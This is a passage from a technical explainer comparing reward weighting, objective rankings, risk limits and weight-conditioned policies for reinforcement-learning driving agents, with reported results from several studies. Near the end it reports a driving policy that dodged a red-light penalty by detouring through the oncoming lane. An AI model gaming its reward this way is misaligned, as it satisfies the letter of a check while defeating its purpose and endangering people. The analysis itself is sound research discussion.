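The standard deviation of the nine predictions is 2.64, so the last column is the gap divided by 2.64. With a tolerance of 0.2, creeping and waiting are tied, since their gaps differ by only 0.13. Going trails both by about 1 or more, so the agent removes it. If the two remaining actions also tie on risk and lane keeping, the agent chooses creeping because it is better for progress than waiting. Going would have been best for progress, but the agent has already removed it. With a tolerance of 0.1, the agent would have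 chosen waiting on safety alone.

The ranking also limits the training targets. Each head's target is based on the next action that is best for its own objective, among the actions that the higher-ranked objectives allow. In the example, the progress head's target can't be based on going next, because safety has ruled it out. This removes much of the inconsistency that Russell and Zimdars found in agents whose heads are trained on different next actions. Some remains because the safety head's target is based on the car waiting, but the car creeps, so safety estimates may be slightly too optimistic.

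The formulas Abouelazm and colleagues use reduce to comparing averages, although they present the comparison as using the whole distribution. The ideal is at least as high as every action at every quantile, so an action's gap equals the ideal's average minus the action's average. When the agent compares two gaps, the ideal's average cancels out, leaving only the difference between the two actions' averages. In the example, the average returns are −4, −1.33 and −1, and they differ by the same amounts as the gaps do before rescaling. An action with a small chance of disaster therefore ties with one that is certain to bring a mild loss if their averages match. Predicting distributions may still help the network learn, but it doesn't make this agent give rare disasters extra weight.

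### Results in CARLA

Abouelazm and colleagues tested the agents at three junctions without traffic lights that they had not used in training. They trained each version three times from different random starting points and tested each result three times. These are the averages and standard deviations at full traffic density:

| Agent | Reached goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 43.4 ± 17.7% | 53.8 ± 16.3% | 2.6 ± 3.4% |
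| Weighted sum, several heads | 49.8 ± 16.4% | 48.5 ± 15.6% | 1.5 ± 1.7% |
| One head per objective, averaged | 39.1 ± 4.8% | 60.4 ± 4.5% | 0.4 ± 0.5% |
| Ranked, tolerance 0.4 | 45.5 ± 5.4% | 51.2 ± 4.4% | 3.2 ± 1.8% |
| Ranked, tolerance 0.2 | 63.7 ± 4.3% | 35.3 ± 4.5% | 0.7 ± 1.0% |
| Same, but ranking not used in training targets | 61.2 ± 4.4% | 33.5 ± 4.5% | 1.3 ± 0.6% |
| Partial order, tolerance 0.2 | 64.2 ± 3.5% | 34.3 ± 3.6% | 1.4 ± 0.5% |

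The ranked agent with a tolerance of 0.2 reached its goal 20 percentage points more often than the weighted baseline and crashed about a third less often. At half the traffic density, it reached the goal in 81.6% of drives, compared with 73.7% for the baseline. Even so, it crashed in more than a third of its drives at full density.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because the weighted agents' results varied so much. If most of that variation is between the three training runs, the 20-point gain is only about two standard errors. The ranked agent's results were much more consistent, which is also an advantage.

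Much of the gain depends on the tolerance. At 0.4, the ranked agent did barely better than the weighted baseline and slightly worse than the weighted agent with several heads. Halving the tolerance to 0.2 added 18 points to the success rate, almost as much as the full gain over the baseline. Designers who rank objectives instead of weighting them therefore still have to tune the tolerance.

The poor result from averaging the heads is weaker evidence for ranking than it may seem, because a plain average gives every objective the same weight, while the weighted baselines gave higher objectives larger weights. Abouelazm and colleagues attribute the result to gains on lower objectives making up for losses on higher ones, but they did not include the fairer comparison of an agent that combined its heads with larger weights on higher objectives.

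They also replaced the gap with two measures that penalise uncertain or bad outcomes: one uses the average of the worst returns, and the other combines the average return with the variance. With a tolerance of 0.4, agents trained with these measures reached the goal in only 22.4% and 36.5% of drives. Abouelazm and colleagues attribute this to the loss of information about the distribution. But the gap also compares averages, so plain averages seem to have worked better than these more cautious measures, at least at that tolerance.

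The partial order did not rank risk and lane keeping against each other. The agent using this order did about as well as the fully ranked one, so the order of those two objectives seems to matter little here. But when the training targets did not use the partial order, the success rate fell to 50.3%.

For the full ranking, using the order in the training targets raised the success rate by 2.5 points but also raised collisions by 1.8 points. The agent trained this way had slightly more collisions and departures from the road combined at all three traffic densities. The differences are small enough to be due to chance. Still, Abouelazm and colleagues chose this agent as their best configuration, although strictly putting safety first would favour the other one. Its main advantage is that only about 0.3% of its drives at full density ended without an arrival, a collision or a departure from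 the road, compared with 4% for the other agent.

### Whether tolerances bring exchange rates back

Abouelazm and colleagues warn that a strict ranking may favour a negligible gain in clearance over significant progress, so that the car remains stationary. The same worry had already led them to give progress a high weight in their 2025 reward. In their 2026 ranking, progress comes fourth out of five objectives, but the tolerances allow it to influence the choice of action. Neither they nor Li and Czarnecki report a test with zero tolerance, so the stationary car remains a prediction, though it follows directly from the definition of a strict ranking if waiting is even slightly safer than every way of moving.

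A tolerance prevents this by letting the car give up a little safety for progress, but unlike a weighted sum, it doesn't compare the added risk with the time saved. If the tolerance is an added collision risk of 10 in 10,000, the car will accept 9 in 10,000 to save a tenth of a second but refuse 11 in 10,000 to save an hour.

Tolerances can also make choices inconsistent. Suppose creeping is 0.15 less safe than waiting, going is 0.3 less safe than waiting, and the tolerance is 0.2. Going makes the most progress and waiting the least. If the car can only creep or go, the two are within the tolerance of each other, so it goes. If it can also wait, going is ruled out because it is more than 0.2 less safe than waiting, and the car creeps because that makes more progress than waiting. Adding the option to wait changes the car's choice from going to creeping, even though it doesn't wait.

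Fixed levels, as in Halder and colleagues' planner, avoid this inconsistency because an action's level doesn't depend on the alternatives. They also match the intuition that exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h is practically the same, while exceeding it by 10 km/h is much worse. But two nearly identical values can fall on either side of a boundary, and then a tiny difference again overrides all lower-ranked objectives.

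Defenders of rankings can reply that a tolerance limits how much safety the agent gives up, whatever it could gain elsewhere. A weighted sum has no such limit. Skalse and colleagues prove that, once training has converged, the loss on the top objective is at most

tolerance / (1 − discount factor)

The division is there because the agent can use up the tolerance again at every step. Li and Czarnecki give the same bound for their agent.

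This guarantee is useful only if the tolerance is very small. With a tolerance of 0.2 and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is 20 points, while the penalty for a collision in Li and Czarnecki's task is 1. Guaranteeing at most one extra collision in 1,000 drives would require a tolerance of 0.00001. The agent would then need value estimates of similar precision, but Li and Czarnecki describe learned values as very inaccurate in practice.

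Even with perfect value estimates, a designer has to allow some extra risk to keep the car moving. Tolerances are also defended as an allowance for errors in those estimates rather than a willingness to trade safety for time, and Abouelazm and colleagues justify theirs partly in this way. But if errors were the only reason for a tolerance, it should shrink as the estimates improve. A perfect estimator would need none, and its car would stay parked whenever that was the safest option.

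The case for ranking is stronger when the options differ clearly on the higher objective. If a car must cross a solid line to avoid hitting something, few people would want it to weigh the crash against the line, and ranking safety above lane rules removes the need for weights. But in deciding when to enter a junction, every gap carries some risk and the options often differ only slightly in safety, so the tolerance determines how the car drives.

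## Fixing a limit on risk and letting training set the weight

A tolerance limits how much less safe an action may be than the safest alternative. Designers can instead limit the risk itself, for example to two collisions per 10,000 crossings, and let the agent drive as quickly and smoothly as it can within that limit. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Besides the reward, the agent receives a cost at every step, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Training looks for the policy with

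the highest J_R, subject to J_C ≤ d

where J_R is the expected return, J_C is the expected total cost of a drive and d is the limit, or budget. An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has one policy with a return of 90 and a cost of 12, and another with a return of 70 and a cost of 5. With a limit of 8, the agent has to use the second policy, although ordinary reinforcement learning would prefer the first. Once the cost is below the limit, the agent gains nothing by reducing it further.

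### The multiplier is a safety weight

The usual training method combines the return and the limit in one formula, the Lagrangian:

L = J_R − λ × (J_C − d)

The number λ, which can't be negative, is the Lagrange multiplier. For any given λ, the policy that maximises L also maximises J_R − λ × J_C, because λ × d is the same for every policy. That is a weighted sum with λ as the weight on safety. The difference is that training adjusts the weight. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard update:

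new λ = the larger of 0 and old λ + α × (J_C − d)

where α sets the size of the adjustment. The weight rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls while the cost is below it.

In PPO, the multiplier λ changes which actions training reinforces. Suppose an action brings 3 more reward and 0.8 more cost than expected. With λ at 2, its combined advantage is 3 − 2 × 0.8 = 1.4, so the action becomes more likely. With λ at 4, the combined advantage is −0.2, so the action becomes less likely.

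Suppose a car that has c collisions per 10,000 crossings takes an average of 4 + 4/c seconds per crossing, and the limit is 2 collisions per 10,000 crossings. In each round, the agent finds the policy that minimizes the sum of time and weighted collisions. The weight then changes by 5,000 × (c − 2) seconds per collision.

| Round | Weight of one collision | Collisions per 10,000 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
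| 1 | 2,500 s | 4.00 | 5.00 s |
| 2 | 12,500 s | 1.79 | 6.24 s |
| 3 | 11,444 s | 1.87 | 6.14 s |
| 4 | 10,792 s | 1.93 | 6.08 s |
| Eventually | 10,000 s | 2.00 | 6.00 s |

Fixing the weight at 10,000 seconds from the start would have produced the same policy. With a limit, the designer doesn't have to guess that number, and most people would find "two in 10,000" easier to discuss than "10,000 seconds per collision".

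Fixing the weight and fixing the limit give different results when conditions change. Suppose traffic gets denser and the average time becomes 4 + 9/c seconds. With the weight fixed at 10,000 seconds, the retrained agent has 3 collisions per 10,000 crossings and takes 7 seconds. With the limit fixed, it still has 2 collisions but takes 8.5 seconds, and the weight rises to 22,500 seconds. The exchange rate between time and collisions therefore changes with traffic when the limit is fixed. Designers should check the final weight, because it shows how much extra driving time it takes to prevent one more collision.

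A limit can also require a policy that no weight produces. With the brisk, moderate and cautious policies, a limit of 4 collisions per 10,000 makes the weight swing around 5,000 seconds, where the agent switches from brisk to cautious. The average collision rate over training can meet the limit, but the final policy has either 10 collisions per 10,000 or 2. Meeting the limit exactly requires the random mix of brisk and cautious described earlier.

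### What constrained driving agents achieved

In *CRLLK*, Gao, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained small robot cars to keep their lane in Duckietown, a miniature town for driving research. The reward was distance travelled, and the limits were an average deviation of 5 centimetres from the lane's centre and 2 collisions per 100 episodes. They compared the constrained agents with PPO agents trained on a fixed reward, in 100 simulated test episodes and across two training runs.

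| Agent | Deviation | Collisions per 100 episodes | Distance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward, discrete actions | 9.9 cm | 38 | 46.6 |
| Limits, discrete actions | 6.6 cm | 17 | 69.0 |
| Fixed reward, continuous actions | 10.4 cm | 34 | 51.3 |
| Limits, continuous actions | 3.1 cm | 5 | 62.4 |

The constrained agents did better on every measure but still collided 2.5 to 8.5 times as often as the limit allowed. Since they gave up no distance, the fixed reward evidently left its agents well behind the Pareto front. A fairer test would have fixed the weights at the values the multipliers reached. The trade-off did appear when Gao and colleagues tightened the lane limit from 7.5 to 5 centimetres, which reduced both deviation and distance. (Their printed update would lower the weight while the cost is too high, presumably because of a misprinted sign.)

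*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* applied limits to a planner for the second version of NAVSIM. Collisions, leaving the drivable area and driving in the wrong direction could each occur in at most 1% of plans. The reward was the weighted average inside the brackets of EPDMS. These are the scores on difficult recorded scenes:

| Training | No collision | On drivable area | Progress | EPDMS |
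|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 95.3 | 78.9 | 83.6 | 65.1 |
| GRPO, EPDMS as reward | 89.7 | 80.0 | 94.4 | 61.2 |
| GRPO, hand-set weights | 93.2 | 76.5 | 89.0 | 62.3 |
| PPO with limits | 98.6 | 89.1 | 72.1 | 73.7 |
| GRPO with limits | 95.7 | 92.8 | 79.6 | 77.4 |

The limits made the planner safer than training on EPDMS did, but progress fell by 15 points with GRPO and 22 with PPO. Neither planner reached the target of 99 for collisions or the drivable area. The test scenes were harder than the training scenes, which may explain part of the shortfall, since a limit applies only to the mix of situations in training. When the GRPO planner started from altered positions, its collision score fell to 85.3.

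The hand-set weights put 80% of the total on staying in the drivable area, yet the drivable-area score fell below the imitation planner's. With limits, GRPO also had to normalise each sub-reward separately for the multipliers to work properly. If the trajectories in a group differ only in whether they leave the road, dividing the weighted total by its standard deviation cancels the multiplier, so a weight of 0.9 has the same effect as 0.1. When GRPO normalised the weighted total, the drivable-area score was 88.7 instead of 92.8, although its multiplier had risen almost to the maximum.

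Zhang and colleagues trained agents in CARLA with traffic rules, such as stopping at a red light until it turns green, written in linear temporal logic. This is a formal language for describing the order of events. A monitor adds a cost whenever the car breaks a rule. With a strict cost limit of 0.02, the collision rate was 0.143 and the car completed 8% of its route on average. With a limit of 0.1, the collision rate was 0.170 and the car completed 24%. Ordinary PPO had a collision rate of 0.262 and completed 1%.

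The experiment gives little evidence that the designer could control risk by choosing the limit, even though these results look like a trade-off between safety and progress. The agent with the strict limit had an average cost of 0.25, more than twelve times the limit. A still stricter limit of 0.001 gave a higher collision rate, 0.229. Each figure comes from three training runs of only 100,000 steps, and the collision rates varied by about 0.1 or more between runs.

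### Overshooting the limit during training

In the worked example, the agent found the best policy for each weight before the weight changed. Real agents improve gradually, and the weight keeps rising while the cost is above the limit. The weight is therefore highest just as the cost reaches the limit, which makes the car too cautious. The weight then falls until the car takes too much risk again. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) identifies this cycle as a familiar fault of controllers that respond only to accumulated error.

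Their remedy adds two terms to the multiplier, one for how far the cost currently exceeds the limit and one for how fast the cost is changing. The multiplier then starts to fall as soon as the excess shrinks. This damped the oscillations and reduced violations in simulated robot tasks. Updating the multiplier very slowly also helps it converge, and the proofs of convergence rely on this. But the agent may then violate the limit for a long time before the penalty takes full effect.

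Such violations can be frequent. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), an agent trained with a multiplier had a violation rate of 90% on one task with a simulated car-like robot and 47% on another. Crashes during training do no harm in a simulator, so the concern there is that training may stop at a point in the cycle when the agent is reckless.

A large multiplier also makes each policy update larger, which can destabilise training. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoid the multiplier in *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control*. Their agent follows a planned path and receives an allowance z for its total tracking error. It learns to minimise whichever is larger, its worst safety violation or the amount by which its error exceeds z. A search then finds the smallest z for which neither is above zero. They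 report steadier training than with multipliers. The method also limits the worst violation during a drive instead of an average.

### Limits that hold only on average

An average cost of 25 per drive could mean that every drive has a cost of 25, or that nine in ten have a cost of zero and the tenth has a cost of 250. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained PPO agents in MetaDrive with a limit of 25. In the densest traffic, 39.2% of 500 test drives exceeded the limit and 31.6% had a cost above 100. Costs can't be negative, so the drives above 100 alone put the average above 31.6, which is also over the limit.

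An agent can also meet a per-drive limit by driving less. When Tetteh and Fleming added a reward based on a vision-language model's rating of camera images, the share of drives with a cost above 100 fell to 19.4%. But the share with no cost and almost no reward rose from 5.2% to 28.6%, so some of the improvement may have come from cars that barely drove.

Risk is also uneven because the agent has one multiplier for all situations. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a single multiplier is fundamentally unsuited to limits that must hold in every state. A single weight is efficient if only the total number of collisions matters, because the agent takes risks where they save the most time. But those risks then concentrate at the junctions where caution causes the longest delays. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making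 and Control Framework* (2026) describes an alternative in which the multiplier depends on the situation, so the weight can be higher at a blind junction than on an empty road.

### Accidents too rare to learn from

The limits in these experiments are very loose by the standards of real traffic. At 10 metres per second, a collision in 1% of four-second plans would mean one about every 4 kilometres. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua argue in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016) that learning from expected rewards can't deliver realistic safety levels.

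In their example, a car is learning to overtake. A drive without an accident has a return between −1 and 1, depending on how well the manoeuvre goes, and a drive with an accident has a return of −r. If an accident has probability p, it lowers the expected return by about p × r. When r is much smaller than 1/p, this loss is negligible, and the agent may accept accidents to overtake more often. Accident-free returns differ by at most 2, so a penalty of about 2/p is enough to outweigh any gain.

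A penalty that large makes the returns extremely noisy, because their variance is roughly p × r², or 4/p when r = 2/p. The last column below shows how many drives are needed to estimate the average return with a standard error of 0.1.

| Accident probability | Penalty | Standard deviation of return | Drives per accident | Drives for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 20,000 | 200 | 10,000 | 4 million |
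| 1 in a million | 2 million | 2,000 | 1 million | 400 million |
| 1 in a billion | 2 billion | 63,000 | 1 billion | 400 billion |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use one accident in a billion drives as their example. Their drives last about 250 steps, so an agent would see one accident in 250 billion steps, over 800 times the experience that Jaeger and colleagues gave their CARLA agent. Subtracting a baseline from the returns, the standard way to reduce noise, doesn't help much because the baseline is just as hard to estimate.

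Replacing the penalty with a limit doesn't solve the problem, since the multiplier has to grow to a similar size before accidents affect what the agent learns. The multiplier's updates are also noisy. Suppose the limit is one collision in 10,000 drives, the agent is exactly at the limit, and each update uses 100 drives. About 99 updates in 100 contain no collision and lower the multiplier slightly. The other update contains a collision, so its measured collision rate is 100 times the limit, and it raises the multiplier 99 times as far as each of the others lowered it.

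The argument is strongest for agents that learn only from accidents in ordinary traffic. Designers can get a more frequent signal by penalising near-misses or by starting simulations just before a dangerous situation. But they then have to know how near-misses relate to accidents, or how often those situations occur on real roads. An error in either figure changes how much risk the limit allows.

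### Safety rules outside the learned policy

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead divide the policy into a learned part and a fixed part. The learned part outputs "desires": a target speed, a position across the lanes, and whether to give way to each nearby car, go ahead of it or keep clear of it. The fixed part, a conventional planner, turns these into a path of ten points, a tenth of a second apart. Giving way, for instance, means reaching the crossing point of the two paths at least half a second after the other car. The planner picks the path that best matches the desires, but rejects any that leaves the road or comes close to another car's predicted position at nearly the same time.

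The learned part therefore doesn't need an enormous penalty for accidents, and a poor choice of desires should lead to a clumsy manoeuvre rather than a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues demonstrated the system on a stretch of road where cars merge from both sides, but gave no collision rates. They call this a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment because it relied on proprietary software.

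The rules protect the car only if its predictions of other drivers are right. If a car that was expected to continue straight swerves instead, a path that passed the check can end in a collision. The planned path also lasts only one second, while a car at 16 metres per second needs two seconds to stop even braking at 8 metres per second squared. The same researchers' later RSS rules replace predictions with worst-case assumptions about how hard other cars brake.

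As with RSS, more pessimistic assumptions make the car safer but more defensive, and a car that waits for a gap that other drivers are certain to leave open may never merge. The planner's assumptions and safety margins now set the trade-off between risk and time, instead of the reward weights.

A crude rule can make driving slower and less safe. Zhang and colleagues tested a PPO agent with a filter that replaced dangerous actions with safe fallbacks such as hard braking. With the filter, the collision rate rose from 0.262 to 0.408 and the distance covered fell from 6.58 to 2.38. They attribute this to sudden stops that left the car stuck.

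Gentler filters change the action as little as possible. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* describes one in which a learned model predicts how the action affects the cost. Suppose the predicted cost is 0.02 plus 0.01 for each m/s² of acceleration, and the limit is 0.03. If the policy outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s², the filter reduces it to 1 m/s². This correction is only as reliable as the learned prediction, so it lacks the main advantage of a fixed rule. The agent's value estimates also have to use the action the car actually took. Otherwise, if the policy's action would take the car into a tight gap and the filter brakes instead, the agent may learn that entering the gap is safe.

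## Training one policy for many weightings

Fixed weights, rankings and risk limits all settle the trade-off before training, so a designer who changes it usually has to train the agent again. A weight-conditioned policy avoids this by learning to drive under many weightings at once. Training works as follows:

1. At the start of an episode, the training program draws a random weight for each sub-reward.
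2. The policy receives these weights as extra inputs, next to its speed, its position and the cars around it.
3. After each action, the agent's reward is the weighted sum of the sub-rewards, using the weights from step 1.
4. The next episode starts with new weights.

The network takes the reward weights as inputs, so a user or designer can enter a weighting after training and the same network will drive accordingly. Without these inputs, the agent would be penalized 0.3 points for a collision in one episode and 3 in the next with no way to tell which penalty applied, and it would learn a single compromise between the weightings.

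### The convex coverage set and hypervolume

There are infinitely many weightings, but a few policies may be enough to include a best one for each. The smallest set that does this is called the convex coverage set. For example, the three junction policies described earlier were brisk (5 seconds, 10 collisions per 10,000 crossings), moderate (8 seconds, 5 collisions) and cautious (9 seconds, 2 collisions). Under every weighting, either the brisk or the cautious policy is best, so these two form the convex coverage set.

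Hypervolume measures how much of the front a set of policies covers. The researcher picks a reference point that is worse than every policy, then measures the area of outcomes between that point and the policies. With a reference point of 10 seconds and 12 collisions, the brisk policy is better by 5 seconds and 2 collisions, an area of 10. The cautious policy is better by 1 second and 10 collisions, also an area of 10. The two areas overlap by 2, so they cover 18 in total. Adding the moderate policy raises the total to 23, although no weighting would select that policy.

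The result depends on the reference point. With that point at 15 seconds and 12 collisions, the cautious policy alone covers an area of 60 and the brisk one 20. At 10 seconds and 20 collisions, the cautious policy covers 18 and the brisk one 50. A high hypervolume therefore means a set offers good options, but it isn't a basis for choosing among them.

### Driving styles in CARLA

Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, let the user set weights, which add up to 1, for four driving styles: efficiency, comfort, speed and aggressiveness. The user can't change a separate core reward, which covers collisions, leaving the road, lane keeping and progress. The agent drives in CARLA and ignores traffic lights. Its input is camera images in which every pixel has a label such as "road" or "vehicle".

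One training method stores past drives and rescores them under other weightings. It can do this because the reward vector doesn't depend on the weights. For instance, a drive that earned 8 points for speed and lost 2 for comfort scores 6 when both weights are 1, and 2 when the comfort weight is raised to 3.

On a right turn at a junction, with all the style weight on comfort, the agent averaged about 2 metres per second and its lateral acceleration stayed around 0.9 metres per second squared. With all the weight on aggressiveness, lateral acceleration peaked at 4.2 metres per second squared. Over 480 test episodes, a higher speed weight made the car faster and a higher comfort weight reduced jerk. A higher efficiency weight reduced acceleration without slowing the car.

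The user can't lower the collision penalty, but they can raise the rewards that compete with it. The penalty for hitting another vehicle is roughly 10 points, including 5 for ending the episode. On a clear road, the core reward gives up to 1.75 points per step for driving at the target speed, and the speed style adds up to another 1.75. The penalty equals about six steps at the target speed when the speed weight is 0, and about three when it is 1. Both amount to less than a second of driving, so the main deterrent is losing the rewards for the rest of the route.

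Surmann and colleagues averaged the collision rates over 540 weightings, so it is unclear whether the agent crashed more often when it drove aggressively. They conclude that the agent adapts its style while driving robustly, but on average it completed only 57% of its route and had a driving score of 42 out of 100.

### A truck that trades time against energy

In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani (2026) trained an agent to drive a truck 3 km on a simulated three-lane highway. The agent sets the desired speed and following gap and decides when to change lanes, while conventional controllers handle the rest of the driving. The reward has three weights, for safety, driver time and energy, which add up to 1. The sub-rewards are all in euros, and the safety term covers both avoiding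 collisions and reaching the destination.

The method picks the weightings where a new policy could help most, rather than drawing them at random. Suppose an agent at the junction has learned the brisk and cautious policies, and each is the best possible at its own end of the range. The two score equally when one collision counts as much as 5,000 seconds. If there is a better policy still to be found, its advantage is largest at such a tie, so the method trains there next. If it finds nothing better, the set is complete. The method keeps training the network on earlier weightings alongside each new one, so that performance on them doesn't decline.

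Pathare and colleagues then tested 500 weightings on five trips each. They dropped every weighting that led to a collision and kept the policies that no other policy beat on both driver cost and energy cost.

| Traffic | Policies kept | Always arrived | Speed of those that always arrived | Driver cost | Energy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 17 | 19.0 to 23.0 m/s | €2.20 to €1.80 | €1.63 to €2.35 |
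| Medium | 22 | 11 | 19.4 to 22.1 m/s | €2.15 to €1.85 | €1.78 to €2.16 |
| Heavy | 17 | 5 | 18.4 to 20.5 m/s | €2.17 to €1.95 | €1.63 to €1.84 |

Among the policies that always arrived, the faster the trip, the less it cost in wages and the more it cost in energy. Many of the others hardly moved. In heavy traffic, one averaged about 2 metres per second and never arrived, but it stayed on the Pareto front because it used so little energy.

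The weights explain this. On an empty road, finishing the trip uses about €1.47 more energy than barely moving, and arriving earns €4.41. If time has no weight, finishing gives a higher total reward than barely moving only when safety has more than 25% of the weight. Discounting raises this threshold because the reward for arriving comes more than 100 decisions after the start.

An operator can therefore lower the weight on safety, even to zero. A collision would then carry no penalty and would end the penalties for time and energy. Whatever the weights, a fixed filter still blocks lane changes into gaps that are too small. When the researchers removed it, the policy completed the tests without a collision under fewer weightings. But five trips are a weak test, because a policy that crashes on one trip in ten has a 59% chance of passing.

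The network also didn't always produce its best policy for a given weighting. Pathare and colleagues report expected utility instead of hypervolume. To compute it, they take the best score that any learned policy achieves for each weighting and average these scores. In medium traffic, expected utility was 0.34 after half a million steps. When they instead scored the policy that the network produced for each weighting, the average was −0.30, with an uncertainty of 0.38. The two numbers would match if the conditioning were perfect. A few crashes could account for the gap, because each one costs €1,000 before weighting.

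### Reusing stored policies under new weights

The truck method builds on 2017 work by Barreto and colleagues on successor features, which are estimates of how much of each sub-reward a stored policy will collect after a given action. To evaluate that policy under new weights, the agent only has to multiply each estimate by its weight and add the results.

Suppose the agent estimates that going at a junction and then following one stored policy would earn 6 points for progress and −2 for safety, while waiting and then following another would earn 3 and −0.5. With a safety weight of 1, going scores 4 and waiting 2.5, so the car goes. Raising the weight to 3 changes the scores to 0 and 1.5, so it waits. The agent scores every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest score. If the estimates are accurate, it does at least as well under the new weights as any of its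 stored policies, without retraining. It may still do worse than a policy trained for those weights, because each estimate is for a car that follows a stored policy after the first action.

### Random weights for every car on the road

In self-play, copies of the learning policy drive all the cars in the simulation. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy this way on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving. Each car gets its own random weights for reaching its goal, avoiding collisions, keeping to its lane, obeying red lights and stop signs, and limiting acceleration and jerk. The policy takes a car's own weights as input but not those of other cars, so it has to cope with cautious drivers, drivers who run red lights and a few who drive against the traffic. The random weights make the policy adjustable and give it more varied traffic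 to learn from.

Users can turn safety down here too. Lowering the weight on red lights made the policy more likely to run them. For a long test, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues gave every car weights that put safety first. The cars averaged over 3 million km between incidents, compared with about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for human drivers in the United States. The comparison favours the policy, since every other car on the road ran the same policy and also put safety first.

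*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* uses the same approach with ten inputs, which each car draws anew for every episode. It then defines three driving styles. These are five of the inputs:

| Input | Range in training | Aggressive | Normal | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision weight | 0 to 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 3 |
| Road-edge weight | 0 to 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 3 |
| Comfort weight | 0 to 0.033 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.033 |
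| Speed limit | 5 to 50 m/s | 45 | 20 | 10 |
| TTC threshold | 0 to 10 s | 1 | 3 | 8 |

The last two are thresholds, and the car loses 0.1 points for every step in which it breaks one. The goal reward, a small reward for moving forward and the time penalty are the same for all users. A user can set the collision weight to zero, but a crash still incurs the speed-based part of the penalty and ends the drive.

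### When a weight does not do what its label promises

The same work tested what each input does by changing one at a time from the normal style, in 1,000 difficult traffic scenes.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Speed limit from 20 to 10 m/s | Average speed fell from 8.95 to 6.72 m/s, and comfort violations rose from 0.62 to 4.83 per drive |
| Comfort weight to 0 | Comfort violations rose from 0.62 to 5.12 per drive |
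| Collision weight from 3 to 0.3 | At-fault collisions rose from 3.7% to 4.9% |
| TTC threshold from 3 s to 0 | At-fault collisions rose from 3.7% to 4.8% |
| Lane-alignment weight cut to a fiftieth | Time out of alignment went from 10.0% to 9.9% |

The collision weight had surprisingly little influence. When it was cut by 90%, the car crashed about 12 more times in 1,000 scenes, a difference that could be due to chance. One reason is that the car loses other points when it crashes. At 9 metres per second, it also loses 0.9 points for its speed and 1 point for the goal it no longer reaches, so the 90% cut lowers the total penalty only from 4.9 to 2.2. The lane-alignment weight had no visible effect, probably because other terms already keep the car aligned.

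The inputs also interact, so a higher comfort weight does not guarantee a gentler ride. The cautious style has more than twice the comfort weight of the normal one, yet it produced far more comfort violations. According to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, the car often had to brake to stay below its low speed limit and kept adjusting its speed to maintain a large gap.

A weight can also stop mattering beyond a certain level. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained a similar policy on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and drew the weight for hitting the road edge between 0 and 1. Cars with very low weights hit the edge more often, but above 0.25 the weight made no difference, presumably because a car has little to gain from hitting the edge. Collision weights also mattered mainly near zero. Cars with a collision weight below 0.1 were involved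 in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of random pairs of cars would include such a car.

A higher weight also cannot fix a badly written sub-reward. Sisask and colleagues tested their policy in CARLA with the red-light weight at its maximum, and it still ran many red lights. In most of the cases they inspected, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light changed, which CARLA counts as a violation but their training did not. In 16% of the cases, the car avoided the penalty by driving around the stop line through the oncoming lane. This worked because the penalty applied only to crossing the line, and the line covered only the car's own lane. Raising the weight further would only increase the incentive to take this detour.

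The policy probably also drives worse under weightings it rarely saw in training. The cautious style sets seven of its ten inputs to the top of their ranges. If the program draws each input evenly from its range, about one car in 10 million gets all seven in the top tenth. That is about 10,000 of the 100 billion training steps, or 17 minutes of driving. The network can generalise from similar weightings, so the shortage may do no harm, but none of these studies compared common weightings with rare ones. Designers can reduce the risk by training more often on the settings they intend to use.

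### Pareto-optimal moments in recorded driving

Recorded traffic might show which trade-offs real cars achieve. Elayan and Kontar (2026), in *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving*, analysed partly automated cars filmed in Washington, D.C., making left turns in the city and driving along half a kilometre of freeway. They gave every time step three scores between 0 and 1:

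- Safety is high when the estimated collision risk from nearby road users is low.
- Efficiency is the average of two scores, one for following closely and one for not causing the car behind to exaggerate speed changes.
- Interaction averages low jerk and gentle braking, which most driving rewards would count as comfort.

Only 43 time steps, or 0.23%, were Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other time step did at least as well on all three objectives and better on at least one. Elayan and Kontar say this confirms that cars rarely do well on all three at once.

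The percentage is weak evidence for that, because it would be tiny for almost any large dataset, however well the cars drove. The figures imply about 18,700 time steps. If the three scores were unrelated random numbers, about 55 of these steps, or 0.29%, would be undominated. With ten times as much data, the expected number would rise only to about 82, and the share would fall to 0.04%.

The comparison also mixes different situations. A car on a clear road can score well on every reward term, while one that has to brake for a pedestrian can't, even if it does the right thing. To learn what a car gave up, researchers would have to compare different actions in the same situation.

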